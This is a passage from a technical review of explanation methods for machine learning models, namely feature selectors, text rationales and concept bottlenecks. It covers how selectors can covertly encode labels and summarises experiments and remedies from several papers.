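Suppose the café's temperature today is 26 °C and Hide gives it a weight of 0. If a fixed placeholder replaced the temperature, Seek could learn that the placeholder means warm weather. Instead, Seek receives the temperature of some other day, perhaps 8 °C, and would predict the profit of a cold day. Hide has to pass the real temperature to Seek to keep the predictions accurate.

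Both networks train together on the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty starts at zero and grows with the square of the time elapsed, because a strong penalty early on can trap the networks in a poor solution. Ellinson and colleagues measured selection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a selector finds most of the relevant features and adds few irrelevant ones. The average score was 97 when the penalty grew with the square of time and 83 when it grew linearly.

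Hide&Seek is also fast. It took five seconds to train on 10,000 rows and explain another 10,000, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and almost 79 minutes for INVASE.

#### How well it finds the switch

On the three synthetic datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek selected the switch at a median rate of 100%, compared with 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. REAL-X also reached 100%, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two redesigns, but Hide&Seek reached it with joint training. This is good evidence that joint training is harmful mainly when the predictor can detect a gap.

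Random replacement hides missing features more easily when columns are independent. If columns are correlated, a random value may clash with the values around it. For example, if someone's card bills are about 50,000 for five months and 200 in the sixth, a predictor could learn to treat the 200 as a replacement. It would then detect which feature was missing, and the code would work again.

Ellinson and colleagues tested this by giving every pair of columns the same correlation and raising it in steps from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek selected the switch in at least 99.4% of rows at every level, though they ran each level only once. Seek apparently never learned to spot the replacements. To spot them, it would first have to learn how the columns are normally related, which is much harder than learning what one fixed placeholder means. Hide&Seek also had higher F1 scores than the other methods at every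 level.

#### Credit-card data

The next test used real columns with artificial labels. The data describe 30,000 credit-card holders, and the relevant columns include bills and payments for consecutive months. Ellinson and colleagues generated the labels with the benchmark's formulas, using age as the switch, so they still knew the correct answer for each row. The table gives median F1 scores over 20 runs.

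| Rule behind the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: product of two columns | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| B: squares of four columns | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| C: a mixed formula with four columns | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Age switches between A and B | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age switches between A and C | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age switches between B and C | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on all three rules with a switch. On the three rules without one, INVASE matched it twice and was clearly better once, when it found every relevant column and selected no irrelevant ones. On that rule, Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant columns, and 26% of its selections were irrelevant. The four relevant columns are bills from consecutive months, which are so similar that one can stand in for another. This may be why Hide&Seek confused them, although INVASE did not.

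The scores on the switch rules are also much lower than on independent columns, where Hide&Seek found at least 97% of the relevant columns. On the credit data, 28% to 39% of the columns Hide&Seek selected for these rules were irrelevant. INVASE's share was the same or lower, at 28% to 31%, so Hide&Seek's advantage comes from missing fewer relevant columns.

When the three systems instead predicted whether customers had really defaulted, Hide&Seek and INVASE had almost exactly the same predictive accuracy, and REAL-X was slightly less accurate. Nobody knows the correct explanations for those labels, and predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer Hide&Seek's explanations to INVASE's.

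With the 89 added columns of noise, INVASE again did better on one of the switch rules, scoring 84 to Hide&Seek's 70. Averaging ten copies of Hide&Seek raised its score to 75. A single copy of Hide&Seek did better on the other two rules, scoring 66 and 77 to INVASE's 53 and 63.

#### What the guarantee covers

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible under ideal conditions. The mask must either fully hide or fully show each value, and each replacement must be drawn from the distribution of the hidden value given the visible ones. The mixed row then has the same distribution as a real row, so the predictor can't distinguish the two.

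The experiments meet neither condition. They draw each replacement from its own column, ignoring the others, because the correct conditional distribution is hard to learn. Their weights are also continuous, which leaves traces. Mixing equal parts of two independent values halves the variance, so a half-hidden column varies less than a real one. A feature with a weight of 0.4 also counts as left out, even though 40% of its value still reaches the predictor. The learned weights on the synthetic data mostly matched the true rules, so these problems may seldom matter in practice, but the guarantee doesn't rule them out.

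Ellinson and colleagues also tried Model-X knockoffs, which are artificial columns built to preserve the correlations between the real ones. Knockoffs should come closer to the ideal draws, but they worked no better, and on one dataset the share of relevant columns found fell from 98% to 89%.

The argument has another gap, which would remain even with ideal draws. It treats the set of selected features as fixed, but a selector chooses the set after reading the row. Take a table with one column that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a selector that keeps every 1 and replaces every 0 with a random draw. Half of the replaced 0s become 1s, so 75% of the values that reach the predictor are 1s, compared with 50% in real data. Any 0 that reaches the predictor must also have been a 0 originally, even though the explanation left it out. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they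 discuss knockoffs, but it affects their main argument too. Random replacement therefore makes a code unreliable but not impossible. In the example, the predictor can no longer distinguish a kept 1 from a 0 that was replaced by a 1, so using the code lowers accuracy. If accuracy falls enough, training is unlikely to produce the code.

### Choosing features without looking at the rest

REAL-X and Hide&Seek both change what the predictor can learn. The selector still reads the whole input before it chooses. The stepwise selection that Oosterhuis and colleagues propose changes the selector instead. They call the procedure sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. It starts with every feature hidden and then repeats these steps:

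1. A network reads only the features already on display and gives a probability of stopping. A random draw decides whether to stop.
2. If the process continues, the same network gives each hidden feature a probability of coming next. Another draw picks one, or a small group, and adds it to the display.
3. When the process stops, or reaches a fixed limit on steps, the predictor gives its answer from the features on display.

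No choice depends on a hidden value, so the final selection can't reveal one. This works only if the selector can't reverse a choice. If it could display troponin, use it to pick the heart scan and then hide troponin again, the explanation would omit the switch just as before.

During training, the procedure samples a whole sequence of selections for each input and computes the loss at every possible stopping point, weighted by the chance of stopping there. Choices that led to a lower loss become more likely. The guarantee against leakage follows from what the selector is allowed to read, so it holds regardless of how well this training goes.

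#### A limit that honest selectors can't pass

Oosterhuis and colleagues also found a way to detect leakage from performance alone. They chose a problem small enough to solve completely, with ten features that are each 0 or 1, and the label

$$y=(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8+x_9x_{10})^2$$

There are 1,024 possible inputs, all equally likely. The problem is small enough that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the lowest error that any selector without leakage could achieve for a given average number of features. A method with a lower error than this must be leaking.

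L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded the limit, as did TabNet, a single network that both selects features and predicts. TabNet made perfect predictions from only two features, although two features can determine at most one or two of the five products. There are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten and only six possible labels, so the choice of features can easily convey the label. SUWR came close to the limit but did not exceed it.

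REAL-X fails even though its predictor was trained on random masks and so can't have learned a code. Its selector can still work out the label from the whole input and then display features that point to it. If one feature from each of two pairs is 0, those two products are 0, and the average label over all inputs that share those values is 1.125. If both features of one pair are 1, the average is 4.75. A selector could display two such zeros whenever the true label is 1, and a pair of ones whenever it is 4. A predictor that outputs the average label for the displayed values would then be close to the true label in both cases. Yet the two zeros are just as likely to occur with a label of 0 as with a label of 1.

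This is encoding by prediction, and training the predictor separately does not prevent it. REAL-X selected the switch in every row of Oosterhuis and colleagues' synthetic tables, and TabNet in about 99%, but both leaked on the ten-feature problem. Hide&Seek's perfect switch score therefore does not show that it is free of leakage in this wider sense. Its selector also reads the whole row, and Ellinson and colleagues did not test it against such a limit.

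#### Accuracy without leakage

SUWR predicted well on new data even though its selector isn't allowed to look ahead. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 new rows of the synthetic benchmark and measured the chance that the predictor ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. On the dataset with the formula above, SUWR scored 0.810, INVASE 0.792 and REAL-X 0.748. A predictor that received exactly the right columns scored 0.818. Without selection, the score was 0.558, because the irrelevant columns made the rule hard to learn.

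The leaking methods had an advantage on the ten-feature problem, where training and testing used the same 1,024 inputs, but they lost it on fresh data. Oosterhuis and colleagues believe that leakage gives a selector more ways to memorise its training data, but they did not test this separately. REAL-X's low score could also be due to the difficulty of predicting from every possible subset.

SUWR selected the switch in every row and learned to display it first, the order in which a person would want to read the explanation. On the same dataset, 20% of the columns it selected were irrelevant, compared with about 10% for INVASE. But INVASE seemed more concise partly because it dropped the switch, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

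Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on two image collections, handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags). They compared it with REAL-X and with a "global" selector, which keeps the same pixels for every image and so can't encode anything in its choice. SUWR was the most accurate on both collections. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more accurate with six nine-pixel patches than the global selector was with ten. On digits, its lead over the global selector nearly vanished above 30 pixels. REAL-X did worse than the global selector on both collections, even though it could adapt its choice to each image.

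Some of SUWR's explanations look as strange as L2X's single pixels. For example, it identified a bag from four patches, one of which was an empty area at the top of the picture. A blank patch from a jointly trained selector would be suspicious, because its position could encode the label "bag". But SUWR's selector chose the location before it had access to the patch's contents, so the emptiness itself is evidence.

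Oosterhuis and colleagues demonstrated this with a handwritten 3. After three patches, the predictor had excluded every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, and the prediction became 3. When they filled that patch with grey pixels and ran the procedure again, the prediction changed to 8. A person can see why, since ink there closes the loops of a 3 and turns it into an 8. Changing the brightness of a pixel that serves only as a code would not have this effect, because the predictor uses only the pixel's position.

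The guarantee requires the procedure to make its first choice blind, so some explanations may begin with a useless patch that the procedure can't remove. Each step also needs another run of the network, which reduces the speed that made trained explainers attractive. Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of steps by selecting patches instead of single pixels, but still allowed up to 50 steps per image.

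Even a better design that can display several features may be unable to avoid the blind start. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that, when every combination of feature values can occur, any selector without leakage is equivalent to some version of SUWR. They also give an example where this condition fails and a selector can do better. In it, exactly one of three features is 1, so a selector can find the 1 and display it alone without leaking anything, because the reader can already infer from it that the other two are 0.

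## Experiments on rationales extracted from text

Codes are harder to detect in text than in synthetic tables, because the rule that links a review to its label isn't known. Researchers have mostly looked for selected words with no sensible connection to the label. In a few experiments, they planted a code or a bad selection pattern and checked whether training removed it. Papers on rationales call the problem *degeneration*. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a rationale that conveys the label through trivial information, such as punctuation or position.

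### A selector that receives the predicted label

Yu and colleagues added a step to the selector and predictor of Lei and colleagues. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole text and predicts its label, and the selector then receives that prediction together with the text. The researchers expected the selector to find evidence more easily if it already had the predicted label. But the selector can also simply pass that label on to the predictor.

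They tried this on beer reviews, where the task is to tell whether the writer liked the beer's appearance. One negative review describes a "really cloudy" beer that looks like swamp water and has "no head, no lacing". The selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no" from this review. The two "no"s carry a little meaning, but the full stop and "looks" carry none, and the cloudiness is missing.

Later accounts of this result go beyond the evidence. The 2019 paper gives a hypothetical example in which the selector includes a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) reports that the selector learned this code. But in the one rationale the 2019 paper prints from this selector, the full stop comes from a negative review. Another code in the paper, which shows the first word for one class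 and the last word for the other, is also hypothetical.

The scores are better evidence than the anecdote. In one test, the researchers reduced each review to its sentences about appearance and let the selectors keep about eight words. They also trained a separate network to predict the verdict from the words the selectors did not keep. A classifier given the whole text was right 87.1% of the time.

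| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Standard, with third player | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| With predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With predicted label and third player | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that received the predicted label let its predictor match the full-text classifier. Yet removing the eight words it chose hurt classification of the remaining text less than removing words at random. If those words had been the main evidence, removing them should have hurt more, as it did with the standard selector. Most likely, the choice of words conveyed the label. The network that read the remaining text may even have learned to infer the label from where words were missing.

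On complete reviews, with 10% of the words selected, adding the predicted label raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%. The share of selected words that came from sentences about appearance fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

There is weaker evidence that the standard design can produce a code without the extra input. When Yu and colleagues limited it to short rationales, it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most appearance reviews begin with the beer's colour, so the two networks could divide the colours into "positive" and "negative" groups. The predictor was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. The researchers call this a clue, which seems right, since some drinkers may just prefer dark beer.

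### The third player

The same paper's remedy is the third player in the table, a network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is trained to make this network fail while its own predictor succeeds. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ is the third player's loss, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\;0\}$$

The penalty disappears only when the leftover words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least a margin $h$. It therefore applies to a selector that picks a full stop and leaves "swamp water" behind. Encoding the label in the positions of the selected words is also risky, because the third player's input shows where the gaps are.

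With this addition, the selector that received the predicted label took 85.7% of its words from sentences about appearance, up from 68.4%, and accuracy fell by only about one point. Two human evaluators read reviews with the rationales blanked out and guessed the verdict. They were right 58.0% of the time with the new method and 63.5% with the standard one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

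Yu and colleagues prove that their loss is minimised by a selection that is sufficient and compact and leaves too little evidence behind to predict the label. The proof doesn't guarantee that such a selection exists. Many texts repeat the same evidence, and a short rationale can't include all of it. On a task that matched similar questions from a technical help forum, the leftover words remained almost exactly as useful as the selected ones. The researchers attribute this partly to each question having many informative words.

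### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use the term *Trojan explanation* for an explanation that carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They list three forms for highlighted text. The selector can encode the label in the pattern of highlighting, or through an arbitrary link between words and labels, such as highlighting commas for one class. It can also signal one class by highlighting nothing typical of the others, so that the predictor outputs that class by default.

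To test whether real systems allow this, they trained a new network to predict a model's decision from its mask alone, a string of ones and zeros without any words. For the design of Lei and colleagues, the network was right 69.1% of the time on IMDb film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. On news articles with four topics, it was right 41.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On medical abstracts with three possible labels, it did no better than chance.

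In a second test, the network received only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. It correctly predicted 57.8% of the decisions on IMDb, compared with 51.2% when given the same features of the full reviews, so the selection had made these trivial features more informative.

Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove that the predictors used such signals. A mask can predict the decision without having been chosen to signal it. For example, it reveals the text's length, and people who liked a film may put their verdict in a different place from people who didn't. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, encoding also requires the selection to add information beyond the displayed words, which a test without the words can't show. The results do show that the masks often contained information a predictor could have used.

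The other main problem the paper discusses is that the selector may make the decision itself. It gives an invented review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If "Iran" goes with negative reviews in the training data even more reliably than "disappointed" does, a selector that has learned to imitate human highlights can choose "negative" because of "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed". This is encoding by prediction, and here the reasonable-looking highlight hides a prejudice.

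#### What a highlight is supposed to convey

Researchers usually call a rationale faithful if it was the predictor's only input. The rationales in all of these failures meet that standard. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the standard is at fault, because nobody had specified what a reader should learn from a highlight.

They distinguish two things that people might reasonably take an extracted rationale to be. It could be a summary, chosen before any decision and containing whatever a later reader needs to make one, or it could be evidence, chosen after a decision to support it. Training a selector on the task guarantees neither. If the selector has already computed the answer, its selection isn't a neutral summary. The selection isn't evidence for the predictor's decision either, because that decision comes later and depends on the selected text.

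Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a constructed example. It pairs an opaque classifier with a rule that picks sensible words to go with whatever the classifier decides. A single network is trained to copy the pair's word choices and passes them to a simple predictor. The result looks like an ordinary rationale model, but the copied classifier, hidden inside the network, still makes the decision. They argue that a rationale is therefore only as interpretable as the selector that chose it.

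Jacovi and Goldberg argue that requiring highlights that people find convincing wouldn't help, because the person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

Their own proposal changes the order of the steps so that the selector can no longer cause the decision. A predictor first decides from the full text, a selector then picks some words, and a check confirms that the same predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Their predictor also trains on randomly highlighted texts, much as REAL-X's does.

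This guarantees only that the words support the decision. If the predictor decided "negative" because of "Iran", the highlight "disappointed" would still pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such a highlight needn't include everything the predictor considered, but a reader could easily miss this.

### Failures that resemble encoding

A strange rationale may be a code, but it may also appear because the selector and predictor settled on a poor choice of text early in training and cannot move away from it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this *interlocking*.

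Their example is a text with two sentences, of which the first is more informative. The selector starts by always showing the second, so the predictor learns to use only that one, and the shared loss is 2. The loss would fall to 1 if both networks switched to the first sentence, but neither network can lower it by switching alone. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to use the first sentence. If only the predictor switches, it rises to 20.

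The mathematics explains why such traps are common. Let $\pi_i(x)$ be the probability of selecting sentence $i$, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss when a predictor with parameters $\theta$ reads it. With the best predictor for each selector, the loss is

$$L^*(\pi)=\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \pi_i(x)\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big]$$

For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the selection probabilities. Using the best predictor at each point means taking the lowest of these lines, which gives a curve that bulges upwards. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always picks the same sentence, and training can reach either end, including the worse one.

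This problem differs from encoding and needs a different remedy. A selector that always shows the second sentence gets a worse score than it could, so better optimisation would help correct this, whereas it tends to make encoding worse.

To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance, and then used the full system to predict palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). After 20 rounds of this initial training, the standard selector chose the first sentence in every test review, although annotators found evidence about palate there in only 0.2% of cases. Accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 83.8% after normal training.

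In another experiment, they put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review so that the mark matched the label up to 80% of the time. At 80%, the standard selector for aroma chose the sentence with the mark in 99.9% of reviews, and its accuracy was 83.3%. When the mark matched the label less often, the selector chose much better rationales, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 84.7%. The mark does predict the label in the altered data, so showing it is an accurate, if unwelcome, explanation of how to predict those labels, even though it looks just like a punctuation code.

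Their remedy, A2R (for "attention-to-rationale"), adds a second predictor that always reads the whole text, with a weight on each part. The selector learns through this second predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. With the 80% mark, A2R chose the marked sentence in 29.8% of reviews. On the ordinary palate task, it raised the F1 score for overlap with human annotations from 51.0 to 58.0. But after the 20 rounds of bad preparation on palate, it still chose the first sentence 97% of the time.

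#### Correlations created by the selector

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, start from the fact that a selector can make an irrelevant feature predictive. Let $T$ be a trivial pattern, such as a full stop, that has nothing to do with the label $Y$ in the original data. Among the rationales that a particular selector $g$ produces, it can still be true that

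$$P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(Y\mid T,g)\neq P(Y)$$

If the selector happens to show full stops more often in positive reviews, feedback between the two networks can strengthen the link, as with the corner pixel that came to signal a 7. The selector is then effectively encoding the label, even though the original data contained no misleading correlation.

The paper's main experiment shows only the first step of that process. The researchers trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for helping prediction. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the first predictor relied on trivial patterns.

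Memorisation could explain most of this. A dozen or so words are often enough to identify a review, and the predictor did much worse on reviews it hadn't trained on. The 58% may also understate how much information the fragments contain, because the second predictor wasn't trained on fragments. In Yu and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a classifier trained on a random 10% of words was right about appearance 65.7% of the time. So the experiment shows that a predictor will readily learn from noise, which the feedback needs to get started, but a code must also work on new reviews.

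The paper's test for such patterns is more useful. A second selector, the "attacker", tries to pick words from each review that will make the predictor give the opposite label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can succeed by picking a full stop from a negative review. The attacker will struggle if the predictor relies on real praise, because that is hard to find in a negative review.

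The attacks succeeded at a high rate against the standard system. The researchers then trained the predictor to answer 50–50 whenever it received the attacker's words, and the success rate fell to about 50%. This is roughly the result the predictor was trained to produce, so a new attacker trained afterwards would be a harder test.

Reviews with mixed opinions pose a problem, because an attacker can find real praise in a negative review. Suppose the selector shows a piece of praise in a share $a$ of positive reviews, and the attacker can find the same praise in a share $b$ of negative ones. The two training signals balance when the predictor's confidence in "positive" is

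$$f=\frac{a+b/2}{a+b}$$

Praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so $a\ge b$ and the confidence stays at 0.75 or above. The predictor still gives the right answer, but with lower confidence.

This method raised the F1 score for overlap with human annotations in all nine comparisons with the standard system on beer reviews. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8. Liu and colleagues used one random seed for all the text experiments. They also show a positive review from which the standard selector kept only a full stop, and they say that they cherry-picked it.

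### Four other remedies

*Class-wise adversarial selection* makes a code easy to imitate. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains one selector to pick out evidence of a positive verdict in positive reviews. A second selector is trained to pick words from negative reviews that could pass for the same evidence, and a third network is trained to distinguish the two selections. If the first selector relies on commas, the second can pick commas too. The first does better by picking words that are much more common in positive reviews, because negative reviews will often contain none of them.

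Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case that treats a text as an unordered collection of independent words. The proof therefore doesn't cover codes based on position, although a rival could probably imitate many of those too. They measured overlap with human annotations and how well people could guess the verdict, but they didn't measure encoding itself. The F1 score rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for the appearance of beer but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma. They suggest that it fell because the annotated sentences about aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their selector picks out only one of them.

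*Folded rationalization* gives the selector and predictor a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns words into numbers. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that an encoder that must process whole texts for the selector is less likely to specialise in odd fragments for the predictor. They also offer a proof that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made only of uninformative words. One step is doubtful because they infer from an unchanged prediction that the selector must have picked the same words, but different selections can lead to the same prediction.

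The experiment is more convincing than the proof because the researchers taught the selector a known code. Before joint training, they trained it to keep or drop the first word of a review according to the review's label. They stopped when this choice matched the label at roughly a chosen rate, then trained the selector and a new predictor together on the palate task.

| Planted match with the label | Standard: accuracy | Standard: F1 | Shared encoder: accuracy | Shared encoder: F1 |
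|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| About 66% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| About 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| About 75% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

Without a planted code, the two designs scored 65.5 and 67.0. With the strongest code, the standard system's rationales hardly overlapped with the annotations, yet it was more accurate than the system with the shared encoder. Ordinary joint training evidently doesn't remove a code that is already there. The shared encoder reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The experiment provides little evidence of how often a code would arise by itself, because the researchers planted this one.

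*Noise injection* makes some codes unreliable. During training, Storek and colleagues replace some of the selected words with random ones before the predictor reads them. The method is most likely to replace common words that carry little information about a particular text. This makes a full stop or "the" a poor signal, but a rare word could still carry a code. The pattern of blanks could too, because the method changes words but not their positions.

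One of their results fits the idea that stronger selectors find codes more easily. On film reviews, they compared two versions of a selector built on BERT, a pretrained language model, one with BERT's parameters adjustable and one with them fixed. The adjustable version had a lower F1 score than the fixed one without noise (27.6 against 30.0) but a higher score with noise (33.3 against 30.5). Noise also raised the adjustable version's accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9%, but the results without noise varied widely between runs, so unstable training may explain some of the difference. On a fact-checking task, noise raised F1 from 36.7 to 39.5 but lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 78.2%. The method also sometimes drops common words that matter, such as "film", and could presumably drop "not" as well.

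FRESH avoids joint training altogether. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use three steps:

1. Train a classifier on whole texts and score how important each word seems to be to it, for example from its attention weights.
2. Keep the words or the continuous passage with the highest scores. A separate extractor network can learn to make the same selections.
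3. Train a new predictor on the selected text alone.

In FRESH, the predictor's errors never reach the selector, so the two can't strengthen a code together. But the predictor still trains on the selector's output and can learn any regularity in it. REAL-X avoids this by training the predictor first. FRESH's first classifier also learns to predict the label from the whole text, which makes the pipeline resemble the construction of Zheng and colleagues. Jain and colleagues call the result "faithful by construction", meaning only that the final predictor received no text besides the rationale.

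Jacovi and Goldberg's mask test supports a limited benefit of FRESH over joint training. On IMDb, FRESH's masks predicted its decisions 54.2% of the time, much closer to chance than the 69.1% for joint training. On electronics reviews, the two methods were close, at 58.4% for FRESH and 60.8% for joint training. On the medical abstracts, FRESH's masks predicted its decisions more often than joint training's did, at 38.9% against 33.5%.

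### Agreement with human-marked rationales

Most of these papers judge a remedy by how closely its rationales match words people have marked, but a close match can't rule out encoding.

Because the beer annotations mark whole sentences, a selector can pick words from the right sentence and still encode the verdict through its choice of words. The suspicious colour words would count as correct selections for appearance, since they come from sentences about how the beer looks. In the "Iran" example, the highlight would match the human markings exactly because the selector had learned to imitate them.

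Asking people to predict the verdict from a rationale doesn't solve this either. Chang and colleagues trained selectors to argue for the wrong verdict as well as the right one. For a beer the reviewer thought looked good, one selector chose praise for its "frothy light brown head" and another chose "really light body like water". The second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth, but someone who saw only those words could easily take them for a complaint about its appearance.

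A poor match is also ambiguous, because it can result from encoding, interlocking, a misleading pattern in the data or sometimes the annotations. Storek and colleagues note that annotators of film reviews marked a few short phrases in some reviews and several whole sentences in others. They used film reviews because the website that supplied the beer reviews had asked for that dataset to be withdrawn.

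The overlap score is most informative when researchers compare procedures that differ in only one way. In the planted-code experiment, the only difference was the code, and the score fell from 65.5 to 8.8 while accuracy stayed high. Without such a comparison, a low score is a reason to look for a code, and a high score rules out only codes that use words people wouldn't mark.

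## Experiments on models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model explains every input with the same list of concepts, giving each a score between 0 and 1. Because the list is fixed, the model can't encode a label by choosing what to show, as a selector can, but it can encode one in the scores. Small differences between scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts' names, which researchers call *leakage*.

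### How a score can carry extra information

In the bird task of Koh and colleagues, the concept part of the model scores a photograph on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label part uses the scores to choose one of 200 species. There are three ways to train the two parts:

1. In *independent training*, the concept part learns to match human annotations of the concepts, and the label part learns to predict the species from the annotations themselves. The label part receives predicted scores only once training is over.
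2. In *sequential training*, the concept part learns in the same way, and the label part then learns from its scores.
3. In joint training, both parts learn at once.

Joint training minimises

$$L_{\text{label}}\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$, $f$ is the label part, $y$ is the species and $c$ is the list of annotations. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much errors in the concepts count. At zero, the model is an ordinary classifier whose "concepts" need not mean anything.

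A person would read a "has fur" score of either 0.83 or 1 as "yes". But if the concept part tends to give 0.83 to one kind of animal and 1 to another, the label part can distinguish the two. To two decimal places, a score that rounds to "yes" has about 50 possible values, so two such scores have about 2,500 combinations, more than enough to identify one of 200 species.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But if the concept part gives cats 0.97 for fur and 0.83 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse, the label part only has to check which score is higher to tell them apart.

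Joint training rewards this coding. If both scores are always 1, the concept loss is zero, but the label part can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The coded scores give a concept loss of −ln 0.97 − ln 0.83, or about 0.22, and the label loss can fall almost to zero. With $\lambda$ at 1, the total loss can therefore be close to 0.22 instead of 0.69. A larger $\lambda$ favours a narrower gap between the scores, but a gap still lowers the total loss. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 give a concept loss of only 0.03, and a sufficiently sensitive label part can still distinguish them.

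### Scores that predict more than their concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on knee x-rays with models that each used just one of ten clinical concepts to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Predictions from the concept's true value had a root-mean-square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 with one concept and 0.42 with all ten, so a single score from these models predicted severity nearly as well as ten did.

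Models with sequential or independent training came much closer to the result from the true concept, which suggested that joint training caused the leakage. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak too. They used handwritten digits, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the two concepts, and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each, so a model given only the true concepts could do no better than chance.

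The researchers trained the concept part first, without any information about the task, and then trained the label part on its scores. The label part predicted odd or even correctly 69% of the time. The scores for "is a 4" were not all zero, because some digits look more like a 4 than others. These scores roughly tracked the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training did not reward the concept part for encoding this information, but the label part learned to use what was left in the scores. Independent training would have prevented this, because the label part would have trained only on the concept labels, which were both "no" for every image.

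Another of their experiments removed a concept that the task needed. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the label was "yes" if at least two of the concepts were "yes". Knowing only two concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, because the two agree in half the cases and the label is a coin toss in the rest. A jointly trained model with scores for only two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy, and each score partly predicted the missing third concept. The researchers then added a spare, unnamed score, hoping it would capture the missing information. It did so only in some runs, and the named scores still leaked information.

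Leakage also makes it risky to treat accuracy as evidence that the concepts matter. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by randomly splitting the space of digit images in two. The table shows how well these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even, first as true yes-or-no values and then as predicted scores.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
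|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is leakage. The first column shows a different problem, which is that a hundred arbitrary questions about an image describe it fairly well even when every answer is yes or no. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. If straight boundaries separate the classes in a model's internal representation of the images, enough random concepts will very probably keep the classes separable.

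### Whether the wing score depends on the wing

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to estimate how much each pixel contributes to each concept score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. Independent training gave the same result, so leakage from joint training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers doubt that current saliency methods suit this kind of model.

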